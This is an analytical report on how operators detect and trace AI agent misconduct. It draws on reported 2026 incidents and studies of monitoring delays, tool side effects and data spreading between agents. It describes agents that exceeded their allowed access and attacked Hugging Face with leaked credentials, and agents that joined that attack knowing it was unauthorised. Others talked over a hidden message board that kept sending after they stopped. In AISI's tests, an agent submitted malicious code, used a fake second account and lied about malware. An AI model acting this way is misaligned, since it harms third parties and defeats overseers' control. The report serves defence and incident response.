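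Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a detailed timeline, and two accounts of it differ on what went wrong. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a post for the security firm SecureLayer7, Hatagale writes that the software combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. He calls this an escalation bug, not a detection failure. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, says correlation itself was missing, so the signals were not combined while the attack was running.

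The two accounts agree that nobody raised the severity. The July 16 disclosure supports Hatagale on correlation, since Hugging Face itself credits correlation with the discovery, although it does not give a time. Detection therefore probably came before paging, but the length of the gap is unclear. It was at most about 58 hours, the time from the first breach to the last action.

Even part of that time was expensive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. In the daily figures that noze gives, 7,677 of these fell on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. This works out at about 3.4 actions a minute from the start of Saturday, close to the three a minute assumed for agent A. Each hour in which nobody received a page cost about 200 actions on average, and 320 at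 Saturday's rate. (The counts include failed attempts and some activity outside Hugging Face.)

The agents' access also grew quickly. They ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 on Saturday. By 22:43, according to noze, one stolen credential had given them administrator access to several internal clusters. A responder who was paged on Saturday afternoon and cut off the agents within six hours might have prevented most of this access. By Monday, the agents had already reached the company's source code, so an equally fast response could only have ended the intrusion.

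Hatagale proposes measuring a monitor's delay in actions instead of hours. The operator replays a recorded attack through the monitor and notes which action first triggers an alert, then checks whether the monitor also raises alerts on a day of legitimate work. This is a better measure for agents, because a slow agent can do much less in an hour than hundreds of fast ones. Counting actions also shows why a monitor that judges each one separately is likely to fire late. By Hatagale's count, only 56 of the roughly 17,600 actions, or 0.3%, sent data out, and most of the rest achieved nothing.

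SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a security training course, says the reconnaissance in the incident appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. It recommends planting decoys such as fake credentials. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so a single use can justify waking somebody up without waiting for a second match. Decoys only help if an agent touches one, but these agents tried nearly everything they found. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research environment.

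### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it earlier?

OpenAI claims that if its current reasoning monitors had been running, they would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many other pages the team would have received that week.

For its review of past runs, OpenAI adjusted its monitoring to catch more of the behaviour seen in this incident. OpenAI does not say whether the deployed system includes those adjustments. If it does, the system is almost certain to do well on this incident, and that result is only weak evidence of how it would do on the next one, which may look different.

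On the other hand, the agents' written reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part for much the same reason. A monitor that reads such text should need little tuning to flag it, so the claim is plausible, at least for agents that state their intentions this plainly.

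If OpenAI's claim is true, the page would have come more than a day before the breach, which means by 04:38 on July 10. That is five hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that the agents later used, so a prompt stop could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But agents had been back on the internet since July 8, and on July 9 they had run their own code in an application that another organisation hosted on Modal, a cloud platform. The page could have come after both events and OpenAI's claim would still be true.

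The claim is also only that staff would have been paged, and the agents would have kept working until somebody stopped them. On June 27, a monitor alerted the right people while the agents were still inside OpenAI's network, but the run continued. The prediction that staff would have acted differently on July 9 or 10 depends more on the new 30-minute rule than on the new monitors.

In preliminary experiments on a sample of the incident's sessions, OpenAI found that software that reviews certain tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. Such a review could matter more than paging someone earlier, but flagging most dangerous actions is a weak guarantee against agents that made thousands of attempts and shared whatever worked.

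### Discovery and disclosure in other cases

The other incidents of 2026 include an AI agent's access to a Medicare portal and breaches during evaluations at Anthropic and Google. Their dates are much coarser than those in OpenAI's minute-by-minute list and should be treated as less certain. "No date" means the date is missing.

| Case | Act | Operator's discovery | Affected party told | Public disclosure |
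|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 (by Hugging Face on July 16) |
| OpenAI's agents, earlier writes to Hugging Face | May 26 | No date | No date | August 26 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | No date |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | No date | No date | July 30 |
| Google's evaluations | May | No date | No date | September (confirmation) |

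The Medicare case shows why discovery and notification should be measured separately. The access took place on June 18, and the government heard about it 84 days later. The operator discovered it sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after the access and 10 to 40 days before the government heard. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time to discovery. The remaining time consists of investigation, legal review and the decision to tell somebody, and the affected party has to wait through that as well.

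For Anthropic and Google, the dates do not show how much of the delay came before the company discovered the breach and how much came after. Between 91 and 120 days passed from the first of Anthropic's breaches in April to the disclosure on July 30. In Google's case, about three to five months passed between the act and its confirmation. Either company might have discovered its breach within a day and spent the rest of the time investigating, or discovered it only shortly before the announcement. These figures are therefore upper limits on the detection delay, and the actual delays may have been much shorter.

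OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case quickly by comparison, telling the victim on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. But the victim had already gone public, so keeping quiet would have been difficult. Disclosure of the May 26 writes, where there was no such pressure, took three months.

### Why published cases are a poor guide to the usual delay

These cases are not evidence that alerts usually come weeks late, because companies seldom publish incidents that they catch quickly. If a check blocks an agent's call, or a person stops the agent after five minutes, there is usually no victim to notify and nothing for a journalist to find. A long delay gives the agent time to affect outsiders, who may then disclose the incident themselves.

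Published incidents can greatly overstate the delay if companies are more likely to publish the slow cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies catch 90 out of 100 violations almost immediately and the other 10 after 30 days, so the mean delay is 3 days. If they publish 1% of the quick cases and half of the slow ones, that gives an average of 0.9 quick cases and 5 slow ones, with a mean delay of about 25 days. Even if every published report were accurate, a reader relying on them would overestimate the mean delay by a factor of about eight.

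Published incidents are also biased the other way, toward short delays, because they leave out the incidents nobody has discovered yet, which have the longest delays. A violation in June 2026 that comes to light in 2027 is missing from any list compiled in October 2026. Investigating one incident can also uncover older ones. OpenAI reported the May 26 writes as part of its account of the July attack, and its review found that agents had first written a file to the internal software server on April 20, almost three weeks before the episode that opens the account.

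These biases do not cancel out predictably, so the published cases cannot give an average delay. They do show that delays of a week or more have happened at a company with a security team, round-the-clock staff and several working monitors. An operator with fewer of these safeguards has little reason to assume its own delays are shorter, unless it has tested its monitors on recorded incidents or planted violations.

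## External tool calls

In the invented example, agent A sends 40 customer records to an outside address-checking service at 10:01, eleven minutes before the alert. The operator does not control the service's computers.

Suppose A's address tool is a small program on the company's own servers. The model makes one tool call containing the 40 records, and the program sends the service a separate web (HTTP) request for each address. Each request passes through the company's outgoing proxy, which relays its traffic to the internet, and then through any machines the service has placed in front of its application. The application looks up the address, may bill the company for the lookup, and replies with a corrected version. The program returns all the replies to A as one result.

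| Point on the route | What can remain there |
|---|---|
| The tool's program | Temporary files, error logs, usage statistics sent to the tool's developer |
| Proxies and gateways | The time, size and destination of the request, and its contents if the machine can decrypt them |
| The service's web server | A log entry, usually with the full web address requested |
| The service's application | The submitted data, a charge, a sent message, a new record or a started job |
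| Caches on the way back | A copy of the reply |
| The agent's context | The reply, which the agent can pass on |

The operator's record of all this may be a single line showing one tool call and 40 addresses checked. If the service rejects a request because the postcode has the wrong format, the line may show an error instead, but the service has still received the data.

### Why a read can be a disclosure

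Every HTTP request begins with a method, a word for what the client wants. GET requests information, POST submits data for processing, PUT replaces what the server stores at an address, and DELETE removes it. The HTTP standard calls a method "safe" if the client is not requesting any change on the server. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, lists GET as safe but notes that the server may still log the request or keep statistics. A safe request can therefore still reveal information to the server's owner.

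Operators can easily make the mistake of letting an agent read freely and checking only its writes. Address lookups and web searches count as reads, but both send information to an outside service. If a law firm's agent searches for two companies' names and the word "merger", the search provider learns something that the firm's client may badly want to keep secret. An address lookup also reveals more than the address. The service knows which company is asking, so it can infer that the people who live there are probably customers.

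GET makes this worse because the search terms usually go into the web address. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard (RFC 9110), warns that this can expose sensitive data and suggests POST as an alternative in some cases. According to *9.3 Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL*, from the security organisation OWASP, the data appears in the browser's history, in server logs and possibly in the logs of proxies on the way. When an agent operates a browser and opens a page that includes third-party material, the browser may also send the page's address to the third party. MDN's *Referer header* recommends POST partly for this reason.

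POST puts the data in the body of the request instead of the address, and servers are less likely to log the body. The recipient still receives all of it. The same is true of QUERY, which *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, 2026) defines as a safe request with a body. According to InfoQ (2026), QUERY should keep many search terms out of access logs. It also makes filtering by method less reliable, because a gateway that lets every safe method through unchecked would let through a QUERY with a whole customer file in its body.

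The HTTP method also doesn't guarantee what the server will do. Fielding notes that HTTP intentionally hides how a server is implemented, so an operator cannot tell from outside whether a badly written service deletes a record when it receives a GET request.

### When nobody knows whether the call worked

A tool that receives no reply within its time limit reports a timeout. The request may never have arrived. It may also have arrived and succeeded, with the reply lost on the way back, and ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, a vendor's guide for developers, stresses that the caller cannot distinguish these cases. (The service may also be slow and still working on it.)

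Whether the tool can safely retry a request depends on the HTTP method. Jena and Dalal (2024), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, quote the standard's definition of an "idempotent" method as one for which several identical requests are meant to have the same effect on the server as a single request. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list, marks GET and DELETE as idempotent. PUT is also idempotent, but POST and PATCH (which changes part of a record) are not guaranteed to be, according to MDN's *Idempotent*.

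HTTP defines idempotence only by a request's intended effect. A service can log an idempotent request each time it arrives, and HTTP doesn't prevent it from charging each time. Repeating a lookup also discloses the address again, possibly to a different server with its own logs.

Retrying a POST request can repeat its effect. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 refund requests and ten time out. In six cases the service paid the refund but the reply got lost, and in the other four the request never arrived. If the agent retries all ten, six customers are refunded twice, but if it retries none, four customers receive nothing.

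An idempotency key solves this problem, provided that the service supports it:

1. Before the first attempt, the client creates a unique key for the refund and sends it with the request.
2. The service pays the refund and stores the key together with the result.
3. The reply gets lost, so the client sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

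If the first request never arrived, the service finds no key at step 4 and pays the refund. Each of the ten customers receives exactly one refund, as long as the retries get through. In a draft, Jena and Dalal propose a standard header for sending such keys.

In ordinary software, the code that retries a request still has the first request in memory and can reuse its idempotency key. An agent's model may instead respond to a timeout message by making a new tool call. If the tool creates a new key for every call, the service receives what look like two unrelated refund requests and pays both. A safer tool derives the key from the business event, such as the refund for a particular order, so that the key stays the same however many times the model calls the tool.

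An idempotency key doesn't prevent a first refund that the agent should never have issued. After an incident, a responder should treat a call that timed out as one that may have worked, and look up the order to check. Sending the request again with the same key would pay the refund if the first attempt never arrived.

### Work that continues after the agent stops

Some services accept a request and carry it out later. Fielding's HTTP standard has a reply code for this, 202 ("Accepted"), and recommends it for a deletion that will probably succeed but has not happened yet. An operator who stops an agent at this stage may find the data intact and still lose it twenty minutes later, because the job is in the service's queue and runs on the service's computers. Revoking the agent's credential will not stop the job if the service checked the credential only when it accepted the request.

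Unlike a queued job, a webhook does not end by itself. It instructs a service to send a message to a given web address whenever some event occurs. If an agent registers one for new customers, the service will report every new customer to that address until somebody removes the webhook. Scheduled tasks also keep running. If an agent sets up a nightly export of 40 records on a Friday afternoon, the export will have run three times by Monday morning and sent 120 records, even if the operator stopped the agent within a minute of the setup.

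The exposure window stays open as long as a task the agent submitted to an outside service can still run. The agent's log may help to find these tasks, since services usually return an identifier when they accept a job. But tools often pass only a short summary back to the model, and if the operator logs only that summary, someone has to search the service for tasks created under the agent's identity. Logging the full replies from the start is much easier.

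### Tools that do more than their descriptions say

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, and it normally cannot see the code behind them. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file. Its description mentions only the file, but the code also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a system that collects usage statistics. A user working on secret software might object even to sharing that much.

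The Brown University team built a prototype to control such effects. A program first analyses the tool's code, without running it, and lists what the tool could do, such as write files or contact the network. An operator relying on this list alone would have to reject too much, because a tool that can write to any file might only ever write to permitted ones. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file or destination when the tool runs. A second analysis checks that the developer has wrapped them all. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the list with the user's policy, then blocks the call or sends the sandboxes their limits for that call.

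Adam and colleagues tested this on a real tool server for programmers in three scenarios, each with a version the user wanted and one the user did not. In the unwanted versions, the agent created a file in the wrong folder, the tool sent statistics about secret code, or the agent published a file containing a secret key.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
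| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This demonstrates that the design can work. It is much weaker evidence that it would work on tools in general, since the researchers chose the scenarios, replayed saved sessions and supplied a suitable policy for each one. The prototype handles only tools written in the programming language Rust. The researchers also added the undisclosed statistics to the tool themselves, modelling them on a recent leak in the agent software OpenClaw, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tools do this.

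Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools' descriptions don't match their code. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard through which agents find and call tools. The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and had a language model compare descriptions with code. There were 2,170 tools with no description. Among the other 17,030, the model found 1,907 mismatches, which is 11.2% of the tools with descriptions or 9.93% of all tools.

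Most of the mismatches concern the tool's main function. The most common kind is a description that overstates what the code can do, and such a tool often fails. Undeclared side effects account for 24.8%, or about 470 tools. These tools changed stored data or settings, used excessive resources or sent data elsewhere. Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem, so more tools probably have some undeclared effect.

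One tool is described as a converter for local PDF files, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Another is described as asking the user for approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it places the order without asking. An operator who relied on the first description would not list the outside service as a party that might hold the company's data. These mismatches can arise without an attacker, since a developer can change the code and forget to update the description.

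The published figure for mismatches is more likely to be too low than too high. In a hand-checked sample of 400 tools, the detector found 97.5% of the mismatches, but half of the sample was tools it had already flagged. Among the 200 it had passed, the checkers found five mismatches, or 2.5%. If that rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, the detector missed about 380 mismatches and found only about 83% of the total. Adding those missed cases and removing the 4% of flagged tools that were false alarms would put the true share of mismatches among tools with descriptions at about 13%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases.

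Neither figure measures the chance that a given call does something undeclared, because the survey counts obscure and popular tools equally. Just 8.27% of the servers account for 60.3% of the mismatches, so an operator can reduce the risk a lot by choosing servers carefully. Shi and colleagues also recommend restricting where tools may send data, which would stop the PDF upload whatever the description claimed. It would not help with A's address tool, which has to contact the address service to work. Code analysis would not help there either, since Adam and colleagues say it cannot examine web services.

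### What agents did with open internet access at AISI

On the morning of July 28, 2026, monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing what the agent in that system had done. They found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where developers share code.

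AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AISI tested how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI isolated the agents from its own systems but gave them internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28.

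Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. The messages are also a side effect that remained after the agent stopped, much as a scheduled task would.

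AISI's technical report, quoted at length in Willison (2026), details the most serious run. The agent apparently mistook an unrelated GitHub project for part of its challenge. It proposed a malicious change, created a second account to vouch for it, and emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. A member of the public grew suspicious and tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used the second account to support the denial. A human maintainer rejected the change.

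AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. Even after a comment is removed from GitHub, a maintainer may still have an e-mail about it and remember the message.

The agents searched, opened accounts, posted comments and sent e-mails over a connection that AISI had given them, without escaping from their sandbox. Many legitimate agents need to do most of these things, which may be part of why nobody noticed for two to three and a half days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it detected the agent only because the agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

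In AISI's test, 10 of 122 agent runs (8%) ended in unsanctioned actions, but this rate can't be generalized to all agent runs. AISI stresses that the events were few, the conditions were unusual, and the public cannot buy these models in the configurations it tested. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though in others it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI is also unsure when, or whether, they understood that their targets were real. An ordinary support agent with its filters on and a solvable task should misbehave much less often, but the test did not measure how often.

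### What the address-checking service now holds

Agent A's actions were less dramatic, but its operator still has to establish what the service received. Suppose the company's proxy log shows 42 requests to the service at 10:01. The service answered 38 of the 40 first attempts, and the other two timed out. The tool's program retried those two, and the service answered both.

The service returned a corrected version of every address, so the operator can treat all 40 as received. The repeated lookups did not affect the customers, but the service may have logged 40, 41 or 42 requests and may charge for each. If it bills per lookup, the invoice will show how many it processed, a number the operator cannot prove from its own logs.

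It is harder to establish which data the service has. The operator's log shows that A gave the tool complete records, including names, telephone numbers and addresses, but not which of these fields the program sent on. The proxy log shows only the time, size and destination, because the contents are encrypted. The size is still worth checking, since a very short request cannot have contained a long customer record. The best evidence is the program's code, if the operator can confirm which version was running at 10:01. Until then, only the 40 addresses are confirmed, but the service may have every field of the 40 records.

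The other 360 records that A read do not appear in any logged call to the service. This is good evidence that the service never received them, provided that A could not reach the internet without being logged.

The operator's logs don't record what happened to the data after it reached the service. The service may have kept the addresses in its access logs and backups, or passed them to a subcontractor. The operator can ask the service to delete them, but A checks addresses all day, so someone has to identify the right 40. Sending the service the times and identifiers of the requests is better than sending the customers' details again. If the service offers deletion through a DELETE request, a success response doesn't prove that the data is gone. According to Fielding, DELETE removes the link between a URL and what the server stores under it, and the underlying data may survive. Only the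 service's staff can confirm what they erased and whether that included the logs.

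## Data passed between agents

In the invented example, agent A hands agent B a summary at 10:03. Suppose it lists the names, e-mail addresses and corrected postal addresses of 30 customers from the wrong region. The operator can look for the summary because it is still on the company's own computers, unlike the records at the address-checking service. But B acts on what it receives, and revoking A's credential at 10:26 doesn't remove B's copy.

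### What agents pass on, and by which routes

| What A passes | What the receiver can do with it | Does stopping A help? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as a customer's address | Repeat it or base a decision on it | No, the receiver already has it |
| An instruction, such as "confirm these addresses today" | Carry it out, perhaps more than once | Only if the receiver checks back with A |
| A file | Open, copy or forward it | No, each copy is separate |
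| A credential | Act with somebody else's access | No, but replacing the credential disables every copy |
| A delegated task | Start work of its own and delegate parts of it | Only if the software ends the task together with A |

A credential gives the receiver more power than other kinds of data do. The operator can make every copy of a credential useless at once by replacing it, but can't do the same for a customer's address.

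The route data takes between agents determines how easily the operator can find it later. A direct message has one sender and a known set of receivers, so a message log shows where it went. Shared memory is a store where agents leave notes for later tasks, and the agent that writes a note usually cannot tell which agents will read it, or when. Shared storage, such as a folder or a package server, works in much the same way, but it was not set up for communication, and there may be nobody checking it for messages. Agents can also exchange data through outside services. If one agent uploads a file to a public website and another downloads it, the operator's logs may show only two seemingly unrelated connections to a popular site.

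Data saved to shared memory can also be passed on days later, in a different session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a test case in which an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it in the report. Someone who reviewed either session alone would find nothing unusual.

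Many audits examine only an agent system's final output to its user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much these audits miss. The researchers built 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, each with private data that the task did not require, and checked 4,979 runs for that data. In the multi-agent runs, a coordinating agent delegated work to others.

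| Where the private data appeared | Share of multi-agent runs |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

A single agent doing the same kind of work leaked data in 43.2% of its final outputs. Dividing the work among several agents lowered that rate to 27.2%, but 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere in the system. The paper reports that an audit of final outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between 68.9% and 27.2%, so it is the share of all runs that leaked only internally. Such an audit would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked.

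These rates depend on a strict standard. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a message between two agents of the same organisation as a leak if the receiver did not need the data, and many companies would not call that a violation. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also old by now. *Loose Lips* (2026) objects that benchmarks of this kind test whether somebody can extract data and neglect accidental disclosure by cooperating agents. That seems too harsh on AgentLeak, whose threat model begins with a level that has no adversary.

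### Why B can act on the summary without breaking a rule

All 30 e-mails pass B's monitor because A broke a rule about where the data came from, and the summary doesn't include that information. The summary looks like the dozens of other lists that B receives every day, and a person reading it might not notice the violation either.

B could ask where the list came from, but agents often accept each other's work without checking it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the spread of errors to agents treating one another's outputs as premises, to repetition, and to agents storing and reusing unverified claims. Repetition can be especially misleading. If B saves a note based on A's summary and A reads it an hour later, the note looks like independent confirmation of A's work.

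Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how far a single false claim spreads through a group of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, and repeated this in six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the claim, even in some groups where one agent reviewed the others' work. This is a hard test for the agents, because they are supposed to follow their instructions.

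In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a claim that started with the coordinator had an infection rate of 100%, while one that started with an ordinary worker had a rate of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An operator should therefore expect a much longer search if the misbehaving agent coordinates ten others than if it reports to one other agent.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model to the spread. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, then:

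$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product runs over the agents $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads. $\beta$ is the chance that one exposure convinces an agent, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The bracket is the chance that at least one exposure convinces the agent. For groups in which all agents read each other's messages, the fitted values were $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. With these values, an agent that reads three others who all hold the claim has a $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%, chance of adopting it within one round. For private data, $\delta$ is effectively zero, since an agent that stops using an address has still received it.

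As a rule of thumb, the model predicts that a new claim tends to grow if $\beta\rho > \delta$, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly messages feed back into it. For five agents that all read each other, $\rho$ is 4, so $\beta\rho$ is $0.37 \times 4 = 1.48$, far above the $\delta$ of 0.025. For a one-way hand-off from A to B, $\rho$ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth however readily B believes A. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and an operator shouldn't use it to conclude that a hand-off is safe.

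They also report that a correction at step 6 comes after 3.9 polluted rounds on average, compared with 1.0 at step 2. This is weak evidence that agents resist late corrections, because the measure only counts the rounds before the correction. It does show how much material someone has to review.

### Following the data from the violation

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what agents derived from it. An operator with good logs can use it to trace A's records as follows:

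1. Label every item the agent obtained through the violation, with its source and the time.
2. Search the logs for everything that an agent produced from a labelled item, such as a message, a file, a tool call or a memory note.
3. Label those items too, each with a link to the item it came from.
4. Find every agent that received or read a newly labelled item, and add its later activity to the search.
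5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a complete pass adds nothing.

If $T_0$ is the set of items labelled at the start and $D(T)$ is everything the logs show as derived from a set $T$, each pass computes:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k \cup D(T_k)$$

The procedure ends when $T_{k+1} = T_k$. It always ends on a fixed log, because the set only grows and the log is finite. While B is running, the log keeps growing, so a trace that was complete at 10:27 may be out of date a minute later.

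Suppose B saves a note in shared memory at 10:28 listing the 30 customers it is waiting to hear from. At 10:40 a third agent, C, reads the note and prepares a call list for the telephone team.

| Pass | Newly labelled items | Where the operator finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The 400 records | A's database query |
| 1 | The 40 records sent to the address service, the summary, the 25 changed records at the partner | A's log |
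| 2 | B's 30 e-mails and its note | B's log |
| 3 | C's call list | The memory store's log and C's log |
| 4 | None | |

B's note and C's call list were created after the operator revoked A's credential. An operator who examined only A's log would not find the note, the call list or the 30 e-mails.

Labels can also prevent damage if the software attaches them while the agents work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces this idea to information-flow control, a field of computer security that dates back to the 1970s. Fides, one of the agent systems it covers, labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces rules based on those labels during execution. If A's software had labelled the records "other region" at 10:00 and passed the label on with the summary, a check on B could have blocked the mailing at 10:07.

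### Where the trail breaks

It is hard to tell which of an agent's outputs came from a labelled item. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next. A language model takes in its whole context and writes new text, and nothing in that text indicates which parts of the context it came from. The tracker can either look for evidence of a connection or label everything the model writes after reading a labelled item.

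NeuroTaint, the tool that Cai and colleagues built, searches logs after an agent has acted for evidence that a source influenced its actions. When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels alongside it and restores them when any later session retrieves it. When an agent then takes a sensitive action, such as sending an e-mail, NeuroTaint compares the content with each labelled source that could have reached it. It looks for a unique marker planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both in the whole source and in smaller chunks. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the action without that source, to detect data that influenced a decision without appearing in the result.

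Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half the scenarios, data actually flowed from the source to the action.

| | Real flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| Fides | 108 | 106 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides, because Fides is designed to enforce rules in advance and the benchmark is built around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint tracks. Fides also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which may be due more to the integration than to the method. In the other 16, it flagged 68% of the real flows and 66% of the harmless cases, so its flags barely distinguished between the two. Fides treats a path from a source to an action as strong evidence of a flow, but the harmless cases in this benchmark often had such a path too.

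NeuroTaint found all 60 flows that left a marker or shared wording, but only 75 of the 85 that it could recognise only by their meaning. Repeated paraphrasing accounted for seven of its 13 misses, and retrieval from memory or transfer to another agent accounted for two more. Tracking is therefore most likely to fail when a summary is itself summarised. E-mail addresses are less affected because they usually appear unchanged in a summary, while a statement such as "customers in the north are complaining about late deliveries" may share no words with the records behind it.

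The false alarms would matter more in real logs than in the benchmark, where half of all cases were real flows. If only 100 of 10,000 candidate flows are real, the same error rates would produce about 94 correct flags and 792 false ones, so roughly one flag in nine would be right. Reviewing 886 flags is still much less work than reading 10,000 entries, but somebody has to do it before the company tells people that it has misused their data.

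Labelling everything avoids misses, at least on channels with a log, but produces false positives. Suppose B handles 50 hand-offs an hour and never clears its context. A tracker that labels everything B writes after 10:03 will have labelled the results of about 400 further hand-offs by 18:03, although only the original one contained A's data. Every agent that reads one of those results then spreads the label further. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", where every item eventually carries every label and the labels can no longer be used to tell items apart.

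The paper suggests soft labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about the labelled source. These would help to rank items for review, but the amount of information is a poor measure of harm. A ten-page report containing one customer's home address has a low score but may still need a notification. Starting each task with an empty context is a cruder remedy, but probably a better one for an agent like B, whose hand-offs are largely unrelated.

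Neither approach can follow data through an unlogged channel. If B's memory store records writes but not reads, the trace in the example ends at B's note, and the operator has to treat every agent with access to the store as a possible reader and check its call list as well as C's. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds that existing defences, which mostly filter text or restrict access, offer no formal guarantee against leaks that build up along a chain of agents.

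### The message board of July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through OpenAI's internal software server, writing many of their messages as folder names. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the server, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

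Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, not counting files. They passed on findings, requests, files, credentials and assignments, which covers everything in the table at the start of this section. The agent that started the board later met another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and gave this successor a dossier of its work. While the successor was active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received assignments that came from the successor, directly or through other agents. The successor was clearly a hub, although the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

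The agents shared credentials just as quickly. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the board at 05:04 UTC on July 11, which was 26 minutes after the agents first extracted secrets there. An alert sent 30 minutes after that extraction would have met OpenAI's target for notifying staff, but it would have come four minutes too late to stop the agents from sharing the credentials.

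One run then used a posted credential to obtain credentials for cloud storage and reported on the board that these worked. A second run, by an agent based on GPT-5.6, used another posted credential to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A third read four files of results that other agents had uploaded to a public Hugging Face dataset. This third run got data from the compromised machines without ever connecting to them, so blocking its access to those machines would not have kept it from getting the data.

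Unlike B, many of these agents had plenty of warning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. On July 11, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary agents misuse the data they receive, though it does show how far data can travel once they do.

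The attack continued after its main coordinators stopped. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including those coordinators, ended at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had the credentials, and they downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on July 13, more than 23 hours later. Some agents had also set up automatic messages that would send information to the board after the agents stopped running.

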